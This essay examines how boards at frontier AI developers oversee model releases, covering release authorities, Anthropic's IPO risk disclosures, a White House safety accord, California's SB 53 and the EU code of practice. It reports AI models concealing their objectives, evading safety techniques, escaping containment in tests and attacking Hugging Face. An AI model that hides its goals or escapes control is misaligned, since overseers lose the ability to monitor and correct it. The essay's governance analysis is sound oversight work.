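At Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, frontier AI is one business among many, and the directors also oversee advertising, cloud services or headsets. Under the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet, internal councils of executives and specialists review models that reach a dangerous level of ability, and must find the safety case adequate before general release. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. A committee of Microsoft's board oversees the company's responsible AI policies, along with environmental and social matters. Under Meta's 2025 framework, senior executives make the decision, and the company commits not to release a model whose risk remains high.

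| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who could overrule them | Known delays or restrictions over severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, and indirectly the trust | Limited access to Mythos models, paused some training |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | The foundation's safety committee | Two training pauses, GPT-6.1 Astra not released |
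| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Alphabet's management and board | No clear public case |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance | Microsoft's board | No clear public case |
| Meta | Senior executives | Meta's board | No clear public case |

The last column may reflect how open companies are more than how cautious they are, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that quietly spends two more months on safeguards from one that was never worried.

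An approval step can also fail because someone skips it. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its search engine in India without waiting for that approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

Directors' independence also matters. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so a director who insisted on delaying a model could lose the seat to someone more agreeable. Alphabet's two founders also hold a majority of its votes. Anthropic's founders have similar voting power but can use it to elect only a minority of the board, which is probably the best feature of its structure.

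Since June, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, no developer's board has had the final say over whether to release a model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration now runs the equivalent of a licensing system, without a clear basis in law, and determines when companies may release frontier models. Directors could come to treat the government's permission as proof that a model is safe, which would be a mistake because the government's main known concern in June was cyberattacks.

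### How Anthropic describes catastrophe to investors

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts their length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length mostly reflects how careful the lawyers were, since Quantinuum's filing used 50,400 words and nobody expects its quantum computers to cause a catastrophe.

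The content is more unusual, because only two of the world's 100 largest listed companies acknowledged misalignment in the MIT study, and neither explained it to investors in nearly as much detail as Anthropic. In passages Nolan quotes, Anthropic warns that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or influence the training of its successors. It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

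A director who read this would learn how the harm could happen, which most annual reports don't explain. The director would also have good reason to distrust a reassuring test result, because the company concedes that its tests may be getting worse.

Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's filing for mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings. Both are right, because the warnings are extraordinary for a software company but mild compared with the chief executive's own estimate, reported by Nolan, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

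By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it won't slow frontier development alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. So the filing is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders have heard and recorded the concern, but it doesn't promise that the company will stop.

### The White House Accord

All of these developers except Microsoft signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as did xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino lists four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

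1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

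The fourth commitment matters most to directors, because it gives them information that doesn't have to pass through the chief executive. It closely resembles the OECD's advice to let directors talk to the head of risk and the internal auditor. But Mascellino doesn't mention any power for the committee to stop a release.

The Accord is voluntary, though the signatories left open whether it should later become law. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) notes that it carries no penalties and that companies can apparently keep the evaluators' findings private. Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

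*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the Accord's practices were already in place at the companies that signed. OpenAI had internal controls when its agents escaped in July, and those controls failed. EY has turned the Accord into advice for ordinary boards, but a developer's board should care more about what each of the four layers found last month than about having all four. A committee could ask for a list of every problem still open after 30 days, with the name of the person who decided that training could continue.

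### What California and the EU require

Some of this is already law in California. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, including how they make sure staff follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than a million deaths, so the law covers accidents that many people would not call catastrophes.

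The most useful part of SB 53 for boards is its whistleblower rules. The developers it covers, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, must give employees who work on AI risks an anonymous way to report a danger to the company. At least once a quarter, they must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except that a director named in a report doesn't see it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the law relies mostly on companies not wanting to be caught breaking it.

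The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says more about who in senior management does what. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to assign four responsibilities:

- a board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles the most severe risks
- the executives who run research or products own those risks
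- another executive, who doesn't run the business creating the risks, supports and monitors them
- an internal auditor or someone similar checks that the process works.

They also agree to give these people enough resources, and to promote a culture in which staff can challenge decisions.

This is close to the four layers in the Accord, which came 14 months later. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused, so the Accord's terms were probably more demanding for Meta than for the others. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a board to vote on a release.

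### Whether warnings reach the directors

Months before the July escape, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. The employees say that the company added no safeguards in response. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary, reports that other employees said the president, Greg Brockman, and the head of information security made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved. Brockman later signed the Accord for OpenAI.

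OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, has channels for raising concerns and has slowed some of its research, but needs to improve faster. His response doesn't contradict the emails, which the newspaper saw. The case is good evidence that a specific warning reached management and changed nothing at the time. Nobody has reported that the directors knew about the warning, so the case doesn't show that they ignored it. Better monitoring might not have prevented the escape, since another agent escaped in September, after OpenAI had improved its monitoring.

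OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October is harder to judge. They told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the stated reasons were pretexts and that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They also feared that the company would back away from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies all of this and says the three mishandled sensitive information. According to the Associated Press (October 2026), Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

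Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while trying to get a real risk examined, and a company can enforce such a rule more eagerly against its critics. To judge between them, outsiders would need to see the messages to METR, the rule, and how OpenAI treated others who broke it. SB 53 may not settle the dispute, because it protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but doesn't list outside evaluators.

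The board could investigate without deciding who was right. The three wrote that messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If that is true, the directors will hear fewer warnings, even if every dismissal was justified. Fewer reports over the winter would then be a bad sign, although management could easily present the drop as progress.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff have found these internal models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, others want training to stop, and some are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its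 releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point. The agents came from a test, not a product, so a board that votes only on releases would not have voted on it. SB 53 covers such cases better than most company policies because it also requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

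The Axios report is fairly loose evidence of what employees believe, because "many" could mean 50 people or half the company. It doesn't show that either board has heard the same views. The directors may have read every test result and disagreed with the pessimists, or they may have learned about the employees' pessimism from Axios. In the first case, outsiders should ask the directors for their reasons, and in the second, the companies need a better way to get bad news to them.

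Either board could find out within a week. The EU code already treats anonymous staff surveys as a sign of a healthy culture, though the question it suggests is whether people feel able to raise concerns. A safety committee could also ask everyone who has tested the strongest internal model whether they would release it today and whether they have told anyone senior what worries them. If 40% answered no to both, the directors would know that management's reports were leaving something out.
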